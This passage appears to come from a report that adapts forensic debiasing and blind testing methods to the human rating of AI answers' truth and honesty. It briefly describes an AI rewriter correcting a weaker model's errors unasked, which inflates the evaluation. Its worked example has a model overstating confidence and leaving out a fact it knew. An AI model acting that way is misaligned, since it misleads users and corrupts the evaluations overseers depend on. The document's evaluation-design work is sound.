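Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) combined the two for DNA analysis in a letter called *Sequential Unmasking*. They wanted to stop the suspect's profile from influencing how an analyst reads an ambiguous sample. Their procedure has five steps:

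1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone, listing the alleles (genetic variants) in it and estimating how many people contributed and whether the test missed anything.
2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude someone as a contributor.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim, and updates the written criteria.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people who meet the criteria are in the population.
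5. Only now does the analyst see the suspects' profiles.

The case manager can still use background information. For example, the material a stain is on may affect how the laboratory should extract the DNA, and the case manager can choose the right procedure without telling the analyst anything about the suspect.

The 2008 procedure let analysts revise their first reading as often as they liked if they recorded the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) argued that this was too permissive, because a record makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are in each initial judgment. They can revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but the laboratory might forbid changes to a confident one or require a colleague to review them blind. A simpler rule limiting the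 number of changes would have constrained the first examiner in the Mayfield case, who revised five of his seven points after seeing Mayfield's print. According to Dror, that case was part of the reason the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach.

All these rules protect the examiner's first reading of the evidence from information that comes later. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that bias from the evidence itself, such as from the words in a handwriting sample, is harder to deal with. Polish causes this kind of bias.

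### The expanded method and its worksheet

In 2021, Dror and Kukucka extended the method to forensic work that doesn't involve comparing two patterns. Their version, linear sequential unmasking–expanded, orders information by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from the US forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, defines biasing power as how strongly the information might push an examiner towards a conclusion, objectivity as how far different examiners would agree on what it means, and relevance as how essential it is to the task. Examiners start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

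Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned these criteria into a worksheet. For each piece of information, the case manager or examiner records the source, gives three scores from 1 to 5, explains them, and describes how to limit any harm. Low scores are better, so in practice the form measures subjectivity and irrelevance. The table shows some of the researchers' suggested scores.

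| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The examiner needs both the crime-scene sample and the suspect's sample, but should see the suspect's second because it is much more biasing and no more relevant. The confession doesn't help with the comparison, so the case manager can withhold it. For database rankings, Quigley-McBride et al. suggest that a colleague shuffle the candidates before the examiner compares them. The examiner sees the rankings afterwards and has to justify any change of mind.

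The scores are judgments informed by experiments, and the researchers let laboratories decide how high a score must be before an examiner should never see the information. The method is also awkward to apply to a polished AI answer, because the answer is the most relevant thing the rater has, which would put it first, but it is also the source of the bias.

Psychiatric evaluation is a closer parallel to judging AI answers than fingerprint analysis is, because much of the evidence is what a person said. In *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025) recommend that evaluators begin with direct records of words and behaviour, such as quotations that illustrate a delusion, and form their own hypotheses before reading earlier diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis can persist for years if each new evaluator looks for signs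 of it. They support this with examples, not a trial. They concede that when a file covers decades of treatment, finding the least biasing order may be impossible, and that applying the method rigidly could oversimplify a case.

Experts disagree about whether to judge a person's words separately from their delivery. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Those who chose the recording first thought it the clearest and most accurate evidence, while some of the others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

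Otgaar and colleagues favour starting with the recording. They cite research in which people found children most credible when the children seemed sad, and the effect was as strong in transcripts as in video. Reading a transcript instead of watching the video may therefore leave much of the bias. The same could happen with AI answers if the words themselves sound knowledgeable.

### Whether the methods reduce error

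Soon after the 2008 letter, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues answered that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to such a common human tendency. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, then checked the studies they had cited and found that several had tested students instead of qualified examiners.

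Researchers have since tested the effect of order directly, with discouraging results. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) had 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, read about a fictional man convicted of rape. Participants filled in part of a standard scale that predicts reoffending from facts such as age and criminal record. All of them then learned that the correct score meant a below-average risk and decided how closely to follow it. Some also read facts that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim.

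| When people saw the irrelevant facts | Filled in the scale correctly | Departed from its result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81% | 48% |
| After using the scale | 77% | 72% |
| Before using the scale | 68% | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were towards a higher risk. Withholding the irrelevant facts made a large difference, but delaying them made almost none. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if delay had no benefit as if it had one, although this ratio fell to 2.75 among people who filled in the scale correctly.

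Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that under the expanded method, laboratories should exclude irrelevant information rather than show it later. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychological assessors have little guidance on what is relevant and often use irrelevant information. They accept that future studies should use experts and test the whole method, including the requirement to document changes.

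The critics also objected that participants learned the correct score, which real assessors don't. This is a serious limitation, because delaying information is mainly meant to protect the first judgment, and the feedback corrected any errors in that judgment. In the table, 79% of the people who used the scale before seeing any irrelevant facts filled it in correctly, compared with 68% of those who saw those facts first, which suggests that delay did protect the first judgment. But Oberlader and Verschuere didn't set out to test this difference, and the extra text may have made the relevant facts harder to find.

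A related experiment, *Blind to the Truth?*, had 467 people score a victim's statement on four specific criteria and then judge its overall credibility. Information about the case had no effect on the four scores, even when people saw it first, but it strongly influenced the overall judgment whether they saw it before or after scoring.

The two experiments suggest that a narrow judgment is easier to protect than a broad one. If a rater checks a claim before seeing the polished answer, the developer should keep that first verdict as the measure of truth, because the polish could influence an overall score given at the end. The experiments also cast doubt on CSAFE's statement that the expanded method is "still effective when used at any point in the analyst's workflow".

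There is little evidence from working laboratories. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a study of firearms casework in which the odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. Blinding therefore seems to make second opinions more independent. It may also make them more accurate, but casework can't easily show this because the correct answers aren't known. Document examiners in Costa Rica have tried linear sequential unmasking alongside bias training and blind proficiency tests, according to the US Department of Justice, but a laboratory that uses all three can't easily tell how much the unmasking order contributes.

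Changing what examiners see can also have drawbacks. In the filler-control method, an examiner compares a crime-scene print with a line-up that contains the suspect's print and prints from people known to be innocent. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* tested this method with mock examiners and found that it substantially reduced false matches to innocent suspects. The researchers nevertheless concluded that neither it nor the standard method was better overall, and suggested changes to make the line-up more useful for clearing suspects. A procedure for AI answers could fail in a similar way if raters accepted fewer false claims but also rejected more true ones.

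### Labels that identify the author

The name of a model or its maker is easy to hide, and a rater doesn't need it to check a claim. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that labels can do harm. They had 505 people in the United States rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof that something works. People in different groups saw the same comments with different labels. The table shows how logical they found the fallacious comments, on a scale of 1 to 5.

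| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about 3.84 whatever the label. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points without a label and 0.5 with a human label. In signal detection terms, the human label reduced people's sensitivity, because it raised the ratings of fallacious comments but not of sound ones. People who saw either label that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

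The effect is large, but it concerns arguments, which readers could judge without checking any facts. An AI label also made little difference compared with no label. Nahar and colleagues didn't test the names of competing AI companies, which developers usually hide.

Labels also affect judgments of taste. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took passages from the French writer Raymond Queneau, who told one short story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Haverals and Martin report the 13.7-point difference between the last two figures as the bias. Compared with no labels, correct and swapped labels each moved choices by only six to eight points. Some of this effect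 may be due to Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him. Follow-up experiments with more neutral labels used only AI judges.

The AI judges had a bias of 34.3 points in the main experiment, well over twice the human figure. But in Nahar and colleagues' study, three AI models rated fallacies much the same under every label. AI judges may be more swayed by labels when a question has no clear right answer. Hiding the label takes almost no effort, so developers might as well hide it from AI judges too.

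Raters who can't see a model's name still know that they are judging an AI. In seven preregistered experiments, *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* found that people thought an AI was more confident than a human who behaved identically. The effect held for visual and general knowledge tasks but was weaker for categorising emotions. It seemed to come from people's existing beliefs about what AI can do.

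This could distort honesty ratings. A rater might read more certainty into a plain sentence from a model than into the same sentence from a person, and wrongly conclude the model was overconfident. Developers could test for this by mixing in human-written answers and hiding who wrote each one. The experiments measured how agents behaved in decision tasks, so the effect may differ for written answers.

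### Removing polish from an answer

The simplest way to hide polish from raters is to strip the answer's formatting, as SciArena does before researchers compare answers. Software can apply the same rule to every answer, which leaves little room for judgment or bias. But stripping the formatting can also remove information. If a table becomes running text, the reader may no longer know which number belongs to which item. Stripping also leaves the answer's length and tone unchanged.

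Splitting an answer into single claims removes its length and much of its tone. But a sentence such as "It opened two years later" makes no sense alone, so someone has to fill in what "it" is and what happened two years earlier. A mistake in doing so can turn a true claim into a false one.

Splitting an answer into separate claims also hides what the claims imply together. Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe in pregnancy, and a model replies that pharmacies sell it without a prescription and that millions of people take it every year. Both statements may be true, but together they suggest that the drug is safe in pregnancy, which it may not be. A rater who sees them separately would mark both correct and miss the problem.

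Rewriting the whole answer in a uniform style keeps the claims together, but gives the rewriter more chances to alter them. The table shows some ways this could happen.

| Original | Rewrite | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is about 330 metres tall. | The tower is 330 metres tall. | An approximate figure has become exact. |
| This medicine may cause a rash. | This medicine causes a rash. | A possible side effect has become a certain one. |
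| The manufacturer says the device is safe. | The device is safe. | Someone else's claim has become the model's own. |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | The rewriter has corrected the error. |

The last change could damage an evaluation the most. A capable AI model that rewrites a weaker model's answers may correct their mistakes without anyone asking it to. The weaker model would then get credit for facts it got wrong.

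Instructions about tone can also affect content. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a model told to sound unsure contradicted the answer it was explaining. A developer should therefore have someone check that each rewrite makes the same claims as the original. This person would see the polish, but it should influence them less because they would be judging only whether the two texts mean the same thing.

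Developers can test whether rewriting helps by taking answers already known to be true or false and giving some raters the originals and others the rewrites. They would need to report acceptance rates for true and false answers separately, because rewriting might only make raters reject more answers of both kinds.

### Hedges as distraction and as evidence

Writers use hedges, such as "probably" or "I think", to say how sure they are. Hedges distract raters from judging whether an answer is true, but they are part of the evidence for whether it is honest.

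Suppose a model writes, "The Eiffel Tower probably opened in 1887." A case manager removes the hedge and gives the rater only the claim that the tower opened in 1887. The rater looks it up, finds that it opened in 1889, and marks the claim false. Seeing the word "probably" might have made the rater more forgiving because the answer was hedged, or more suspicious of the date before looking it up, even though the source would have been the same.

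The rater then sees the original sentence and some evidence of how sure the model was. When the developer asked the same question neutrally ten times, the model answered 1887 six times. "Probably" reasonably describes six out of ten, so the answer was false but honest. The table compares this answer with three others, each from a model that gave the stated year in six of ten neutral trials.

| Answer | True? | Honest about confidence? |
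|---|---|---|
| It probably opened in 1887. | No | Yes |
| There is no doubt that it opened in 1887. | No | No |
| It probably opened in 1889. | Yes | Yes |
| There is no doubt that it opened in 1889. | Yes | No |

A rater who saw everything at once and gave a single score might well prefer the last answer, which is correct and confidently worded, even though it overstates the model's confidence as much as the second answer does. If the hedge stayed hidden throughout, the rater couldn't tell the third and fourth answers apart. Showing the hedge after the rater has judged the claim allows a fair judgment of both the claim's accuracy and the confidence expressed.

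With this order, a rater who has just marked a claim false may judge its honesty more harshly, and consider "probably" too confident because the claim was wrong. The developer could avoid this by asking a second rater, who doesn't know the first verdict, to judge honesty. Agreement across ten trials is only a rough measure of a model's confidence, because it can depend on how the developer words the question and sets up the model.

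The case manager also has to work out which words are hedges. In "This medicine may cause a rash", "may" describes what the medicine does to some people, and removing it would change the claim. In "The tower may have opened in 1887", "may" expresses the model's uncertainty, so the case manager should hide it from the rater who checks the date.

Some of these decisions will be wrong, and raters will sometimes see from the original answer that the claim they checked differs slightly from the one the model made. They need to be able to correct their verdict when this happens. As in linear sequential unmasking, they should record both verdicts and the reason for the change, so that the developer can tell whether they changed their verdict because the original answer contained a qualification missing from the claim they checked, or because it was well written.

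## Measuring raters with hidden test items

A developer who changes what raters see needs test items with known answers to measure whether the raters make fewer mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which answers in ordinary work are true. People may work differently when they know they're being tested, so the developer has to hide the items among ordinary work. A forensic laboratory in Houston has done this since 2015 and has published detailed results.

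### Open tests

Accredited forensic laboratories must give their examiners proficiency tests, which they usually get from a vendor. Most of these are open, meaning examiners know they are being tested. The items also tend to be easy. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) note that the expected answer is typically a clear match or a clear non-match, whereas casework includes bullets too damaged to support either conclusion.

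Laboratories seem to perform better when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study that sent laboratories both declared tests and tests disguised as routine submissions. The laboratories made more errors of both kinds on the disguised samples. Laboratory methods have changed a great deal since then, but few laboratories have repeated the comparison.

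Most modern error rates for firearms examiners come from declared studies, in which examiners know they are being tested. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteers make 8,640 comparisons. They estimated that examiners wrongly match 0.7% of bullets and 0.9% of cartridge cases (the metal shells that hold the bullet and powder) from different guns. But volunteers may be better than other examiners, and they called well over 40% of the comparisons inconclusive, as *A call for open science in forensics* points out. Examiners make fewer errors if they call the hardest comparisons inconclusive.

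### The Houston programme

The Houston Forensic Science Center mainly serves the city's police. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, runs the hidden tests. Staff take a suspect's name from a fake-name website, an address from an online map and a case number from the police department's own system. Officers let the division submit requests in their names, and the division tells them after each one so that a follow-up call from an analyst doesn't expose the test. For fingerprint cases, staff leave their own prints, which the local database lists under aliases. Managers in the firearms section prepare the bullets and cartridge cases, using guns from the laboratory's collection or guns the police plan to destroy.

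*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article about the programme, says the programme requires case managers. Real requests already reach analysts through case managers, so a mock request can arrive the same way.

By 2018, the laboratory aimed for mock cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly casework. By the end of that year, it had completed 901 mock cases, all satisfactorily, and analysts had recognised 51 (about 6%) as tests. They recognised a higher share in drugs (31 of 284) and firearms (3 of 25).

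Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began writing with their other hand. One set of fingerprints was "too good", and a crowbar had prints where nobody using it would put their hands. One examiner correctly suspected that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", though she had never examined it before.

Analysts who spot a test receive a Starbucks gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. The laboratory uses their reports to make better fakes, but Hundl and colleagues say the reward has made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Some analysts may have had suspicions they didn't report, so 51 is a minimum.

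The answer key can be wrong too. The Quality Division once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs when the division expected only one. Test material can also get mixed into real data. Minutes from the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) record that the laboratory accidentally uploaded two mock DNA profiles to CODIS, the national DNA database. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by leaving false test answers, along with raters' approval of them, in a reward model's training data.

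The supplies cost little except in toxicology, but Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff.

### Results for firearms

Between December 2015 and June 2021, Houston's firearms examiners completed 51 mock cases. These included 529 comparisons for which the laboratory knew whether the items came from the same gun. The table shows the examiners' conclusions, calculated from the figures that Neuman and colleagues report.

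| Truth | Same gun | Different guns | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386) | 267 | 0 | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns (143) | 0 | 37 | 106 (74%) |

The examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations, but they called 225 comparisons inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues report this as 40.3% of 558 results, which include 29 items unfit for comparison. Excluding those items, the share is 42.5% of 529 comparisons.

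The laboratory deliberately chose some difficult items, such as bullets from Glock pistols, which leave poor marks. Examiners may therefore reach a verdict more often in real casework. Two examiners also had to agree on each conclusion, and the second could usually see what the first had decided, so the results don't give an error rate for one person working alone.

### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

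Neither the Houston laboratory nor the examiners' professional association counts an inconclusive result as an error. Neuman and colleagues compare it to the detection limit of a toxicology test: the test can miss a drug when there is too little to measure. If a bullet has too few marks to support a verdict, "inconclusive" is an accurate report, and forcing the examiner to choose would produce errors. But they accept that an inconclusive result may point to a problem when the examiner should have been able to decide.

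In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the statistician Maria Cuellar says that a student who answered "inconclusive" on her exam would plainly not know the answer. Counting every inconclusive as wrong could raise a reported error rate of 1% to around 50%, though Cuellar doesn't claim the real rate is that high.

Critics also suspect that examiners use the "inconclusive" category strategically. The psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the Houston laboratory's director, reanalysed the laboratory's data in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025). (The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to behave differently when someone is studying them.) According to Undark, examiners who realised they had a mock case were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. If that is right, examiners look more accurate in open tests partly because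 they avoid risky verdicts.

The finding is fragile. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised mock samples, and they may have recognised samples that were unusual in other ways. Other researchers have disputed the analysis, and the journal's editor told Undark that it had opened an investigation.

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, shows how much measured accuracy depends on the scoring. In it, 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons. When they gave a definite verdict on cartridge cases from different guns, they were right 99.1% of the time. But they correctly eliminated only 63.5% of all the different-gun pairs, because they called most of the rest inconclusive. The first figure measures how reliable a definite verdict on such a pair is, and the second measures how often the method detects that the guns differ.

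Inconclusive results were also evidence that the guns were different. Examiners called 35.9% of different-gun pairs inconclusive and 6.5% of same-gun pairs, so an inconclusive result multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 5.6. The same calculation for Houston gives a factor of 2.4 (74% divided by 31%). A court that ignores inconclusive results may therefore discard evidence that favours the defendant.

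In Guyll and colleagues' study, some examiners often called different-gun pairs inconclusive, while others rarely or never did. Two equally skilled examiners can therefore have different error rates if their decision thresholds differ.

Reporting inconclusives separately is a practical way to handle the dispute. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend this approach for handwriting examiners in *Reply to Kukucka*. They count inconclusives as neither errors nor correct answers and publish rates calculated in several ways.

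People who rate AI answers need a "cannot tell" option for similar reasons. Some claims are impossible to settle in a few minutes, and a rater without the option has to guess. But the option also lets raters avoid errors. Suppose that two raters each judge 100 false claims:

| Rater | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | "Cannot tell" | False-accept rate, all claims | False-accept rate, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
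| A | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 5 | 15 | 80 | 5% | 25% |

Rater B looks much better by the first rate and slightly worse by the second. If the developer treats "cannot tell" as a pass, B lets through 85 false claims and A only 20. The developer should report how often each rater gave each of the three responses, separately for true and false claims. This would also show whether raters switch from "cannot tell" to "correct" when an answer is polished, which a yes/no form would not record.

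### Attention checks and golden questions

Researchers who collect ratings of AI answers often include attention checks, such as an answer to the wrong question or an instruction to pick the first option. These catch people who aren't reading, but they don't show whether a careful reader can recognise a falsehood. Hosking and colleagues' raters passed over 97% of their attention checks and still missed many factual errors.

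Gold questions, also called golden questions, are closer to Houston's mock cases. They look like ordinary tasks but have known answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes them as a fundamental and widely used form of quality control in crowdwork.

It is less clear how often AI developers use hidden test items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that annotation for language models relies on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. They argue that a golden question, or hidden test item, should have a very certain answer and the same format as the rest of the work.

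To find such questions, Liu and colleagues picked the pairs of answers where a reward model was most confident about which one people would prefer. On most of the six datasets, its predictions for the most confident tenth of pairs matched people's choices more than 90% of the time. They then compared these questions with instructed ones ("Please select the first option") in an experiment with 90 annotators. Annotators who got every golden question right did better on the remaining work than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger with the disguised questions, so they were better at identifying good annotators.

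This method would be a poor way to test whether polish sways raters. The known answer is the one people are expected to prefer, which may not be the true one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour features such as length and lists more than people do. A rater who shares that taste could pass the test because of the bias the developer wants to measure.

When annotators are paid a bonus for passing a test, adding questions makes the result reliable much more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. Liu and colleagues analyse such a bonus for a test on *n* golden questions. Annotators can respond to a more precise test by doing just enough to pass, which keeps them close to the pass mark. The variance of the pass/fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), whereas it would shrink much faster if annotators always worked equally hard.

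### Crossing truth with polish

A better set would contain four kinds of answer: true and plain, true and polished, false and plain, and false and polished. A developer could write all four about the same fact. For example, two answers could give the correct year for the Eiffel Tower's opening, 1889, and two could give 1887.

Each rater should see only one of the four versions, since anyone who saw two would probably notice the test. If the developer rotates the versions among raters, every fact appears equally often in each form. Without this rotation, differences in how hard the facts are to check could be mistaken for an effect of polish. Friedman and colleagues' comparison of answer lengths had this weakness.

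Suppose that raters accept these shares of the answers:

| Style | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Polished | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Polish raised the acceptance rate by 15 percentage points for false answers and by five points for true ones. It mostly made raters more willing to accept any answer, a shift in the decision threshold (*c*), and only slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones, which is measured by sensitivity (*d′*). The test needed both true and false answers to separate the threshold shift from the loss of sensitivity, and both polished and unpolished answers to show that polish contributed.

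Half of the hidden items should be false, even if only a tenth of ordinary answers are. If nearly all the hidden items are true, raters can score well by accepting everything. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that very uneven answers are the biggest threat to tests of this kind. Because hidden items make up just 5% of the work, raters would see false answers 12% of the time instead of 10%, which they are unlikely to notice.

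### How many judgements are needed

A rater who makes no errors on a test may still have an error rate well above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent judgements is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

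If a rater makes no errors on 100 hidden test items, the upper 95% confidence limit on their error rate is about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a perfect score on 299 items. To measure the false-accept rate, all of these items must be false.

Houston's examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, but by the same formula the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Counting only the 37 comparisons in which they gave a verdict, it could be nearly 8%. Even these limits are too low, because many comparisons came from the same case.

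Detecting the effect of polish takes more judgements. To compare two acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For false-accept rates of 50% and 35%, *n* is 167, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. Testing all four kinds of answer would therefore take about 680 judgements.

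Smaller effects take many more judgements to detect. Distinguishing 50% from 45% takes nearly 1,600 judgements per group. In the example above, polish raised acceptance of true answers from 85% to 90%, and detecting that rise would take about 680 per group. To show that polish raised acceptance of false answers more than acceptance of true ones, the developer would need about 550 judgements in each of four groups (true and false answers, each polished and unpolished), or 2,200 in total.

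A large team can reach these numbers quickly, but measuring one rater's error rate takes much longer. Suppose that 50 raters each judge 200 answers a week and that 5% of these are hidden tests. The team would make 500 test judgements a week, or 125 of each kind, and would reach 170 of each in less than two weeks. A single rater would see only five false test items a week and would need 20 weeks to judge 100.

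These calculations assume that the judgements are independent. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) explains that they often aren't, because each examiner makes several judgements and several examiners judge the same item. In Monson and colleagues' study, a few examiners made most of the errors. If 17 raters judge ten items each and judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 170 judgements estimate the team's error rate only about as precisely as 90 independent ones would.

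Using the same raters for plain and polished items makes the two easier to compare, because a lenient rater is lenient about both. It doesn't make up for testing too few facts, because a developer who collects 170 judgements on five false answers learns mostly about those five.

### Known answers and suspicious raters

The source of the known answer depends on the type of question. For a date or a legal rule, the developer can record the answer and an authoritative source. The developer can often check mathematics answers and computer programs automatically, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Medical and scientific claims need experts to judge them separately, without seeing the polished version.

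Experts will disagree about some claims, and discarding those claims makes the answer key more reliable but the test easier. Raters' error rate on the remaining claims, which have clear answers, may understate their error rate on disputed ones. The remaining claims should still be hard to guess, such as an obscure date that is certain but that few raters know.

The errors in test items should also resemble those that current models make. The false claim that ten cups of coffee a day cures stress, from Wu and Aji's study, would test little more than whether raters are paying attention. Errors that experts have found in a model's answers are more representative than planted ones, and correcting them gives the developer a true version of each answer to pair with the false one.

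Raters will look for patterns, as Houston's analysts did. They might notice that one in every 20 answers has an unusually crude mistake, or that the polished versions all sound alike because the same model rewrote them. Small pools of gold questions are especially risky because workers see the same questions again and flag them. One rule of thumb sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of answers a person labels, so someone who labels 400 answers would get 20. That happens to match Houston's target of 5%, but the rule comes from tasks such as guessing a product's price and doesn't account for polish.

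Raters can report items they suspect are tests, and the developer can compare results with and without those items. But discarding them would bias the result, because a glaring error may be what makes a rater suspect a test. The discarded items would then include many errors that raters caught, and the false-accept rate on the remaining items would be too high.

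## A protocol for rating honesty and how well its parts are supported

Hidden test items measure how often raters accept false claims, but they don't prevent those errors or show whether the model was honest. So a protocol for rating honesty also has to control what raters see and include evidence of what the model holds to be true.

No published protocol seems to apply all the main forensic safeguards to AI answers, though some researchers use one or two. Forensic scientists have begun to worry about polish in their own laboratories. *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, a May 2026 article in the magazine of the laboratory supplier Promega, warns that a "polished AI-generated summary" might influence a reviewer.

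The protocol below has seven steps. Researchers have tested parts of most of them separately, but not the whole combination.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and whether Parisians liked it. A model replies:

> **The Eiffel Tower's opening**
>
> The Eiffel Tower undoubtedly opened in **1887** (source: a history of its construction). Nearly two million people visited it during the World's Fair (source: the tower's official website).

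The date is wrong and the visitor figure is right. The answer also leaves out that prominent artists and writers published a protest against the tower during its construction.

1. A case manager removes the model's name, the heading and the bold type. The case manager also puts neutral questions to the model, ten times each, and keeps the replies for later. The model gives 1887 as the opening year six times and 1889 four times. Asked whether anyone opposed the tower, it describes the protest every time.
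2. The rater sees questions instead of the answer: when did the tower open, how many people visited it during the World's Fair, and did Parisians like it? The rater looks these up and writes down 1889, nearly two million, and that opinion was divided, with a well-known protest in 1887.
3. The rater now sees two plain claims, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887" and "Nearly two million people visited the tower during the World's Fair", and can mark each one true, false or cannot tell. The rater marks the date false and the visitor figure true, and the software locks both verdicts.
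4. The case manager reveals the word "undoubtedly", the two citations and the model's neutral replies. The rater marks the confidence as overstated, because the model chose 1887 only six times in ten. The page cited for the date gives 1887 as the start of construction, so the rater marks that citation as not supporting the claim.
5. The rater reads the original answer and compares it with the notes from step 2. The visitor figure on its own suggests that Parisians liked the tower, and the model left out a protest it knew about, so the rater marks the answer as misleading by omission. If the full text changes the rater's mind about either claim, the rater records the new verdict and the reason beside the old one.
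6. A second rater repeats steps 2 to 5 without seeing the first rater's work. A supervisor compares the results before the two raters discuss them.
7. The case manager mixes hidden items into the raters' ordinary work, some plain and some polished. The developer uses the raters' verdicts on these items to estimate their error rates and correct the overall results.

The developer ends up with separate results for truth, confidence, citations and omission.

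### How far researchers have tested each step

| Step | Evidence so far | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove names and formatting | Effect of author labels tested on people rating text; stripped formatting in use | Length and tone remain |
| 2. Gather evidence first | Help from evidence tested on AI raters; the order tested only in related tasks | Some claims have no clear source |
| 3. Rate plain claims and lock the verdicts | Claim checking tested on AI raters; locking comes from forensic practice | Splitting an answer can change its meaning |
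| 4. Rate confidence and citations for fit | Untested as a separate step | The model's beliefs are hard to establish |
| 5. Rate emphasis and omission, and log changes | Rating untested; logging comes from forensic practice | Raters may not agree on what matters |
| 6. Repeat the work blind | Tested in forensic laboratories; combining independent ratings tested on AI raters | Both raters may share a bias |
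| 7. Add hidden items | Tested in forensic laboratories and on annotators, but not as a measure of polish | Error rates differ between models |

An answer's length may still influence raters when names are hidden and every answer has the same layout. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took both steps when they had 149 physicians compare medical answers from four AI tools. Every tool won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. The researchers didn't vary length separately, so the longer answers may really have been more accurate.

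The same study gives a reason to rate citations separately. About two thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations, but still had to rate the quality of the sources. OpenEvidence, the medical tool that won overall, had its largest lead on that question. The text may have named some guidelines or trials, but the physicians may also have assumed that a good answer had good sources. OpenEvidence also supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. The physicians barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify (0.09, where 0 is chance level). A narrower question, such as whether a particular page supports a particular claim, would probably get more consistent ratings.

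*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a similar precaution. The researchers removed formatting markers, turn counts and response-length data before psychiatrists evaluated transcripts. This shows that the step is practical but doesn't show how much it improves ratings.

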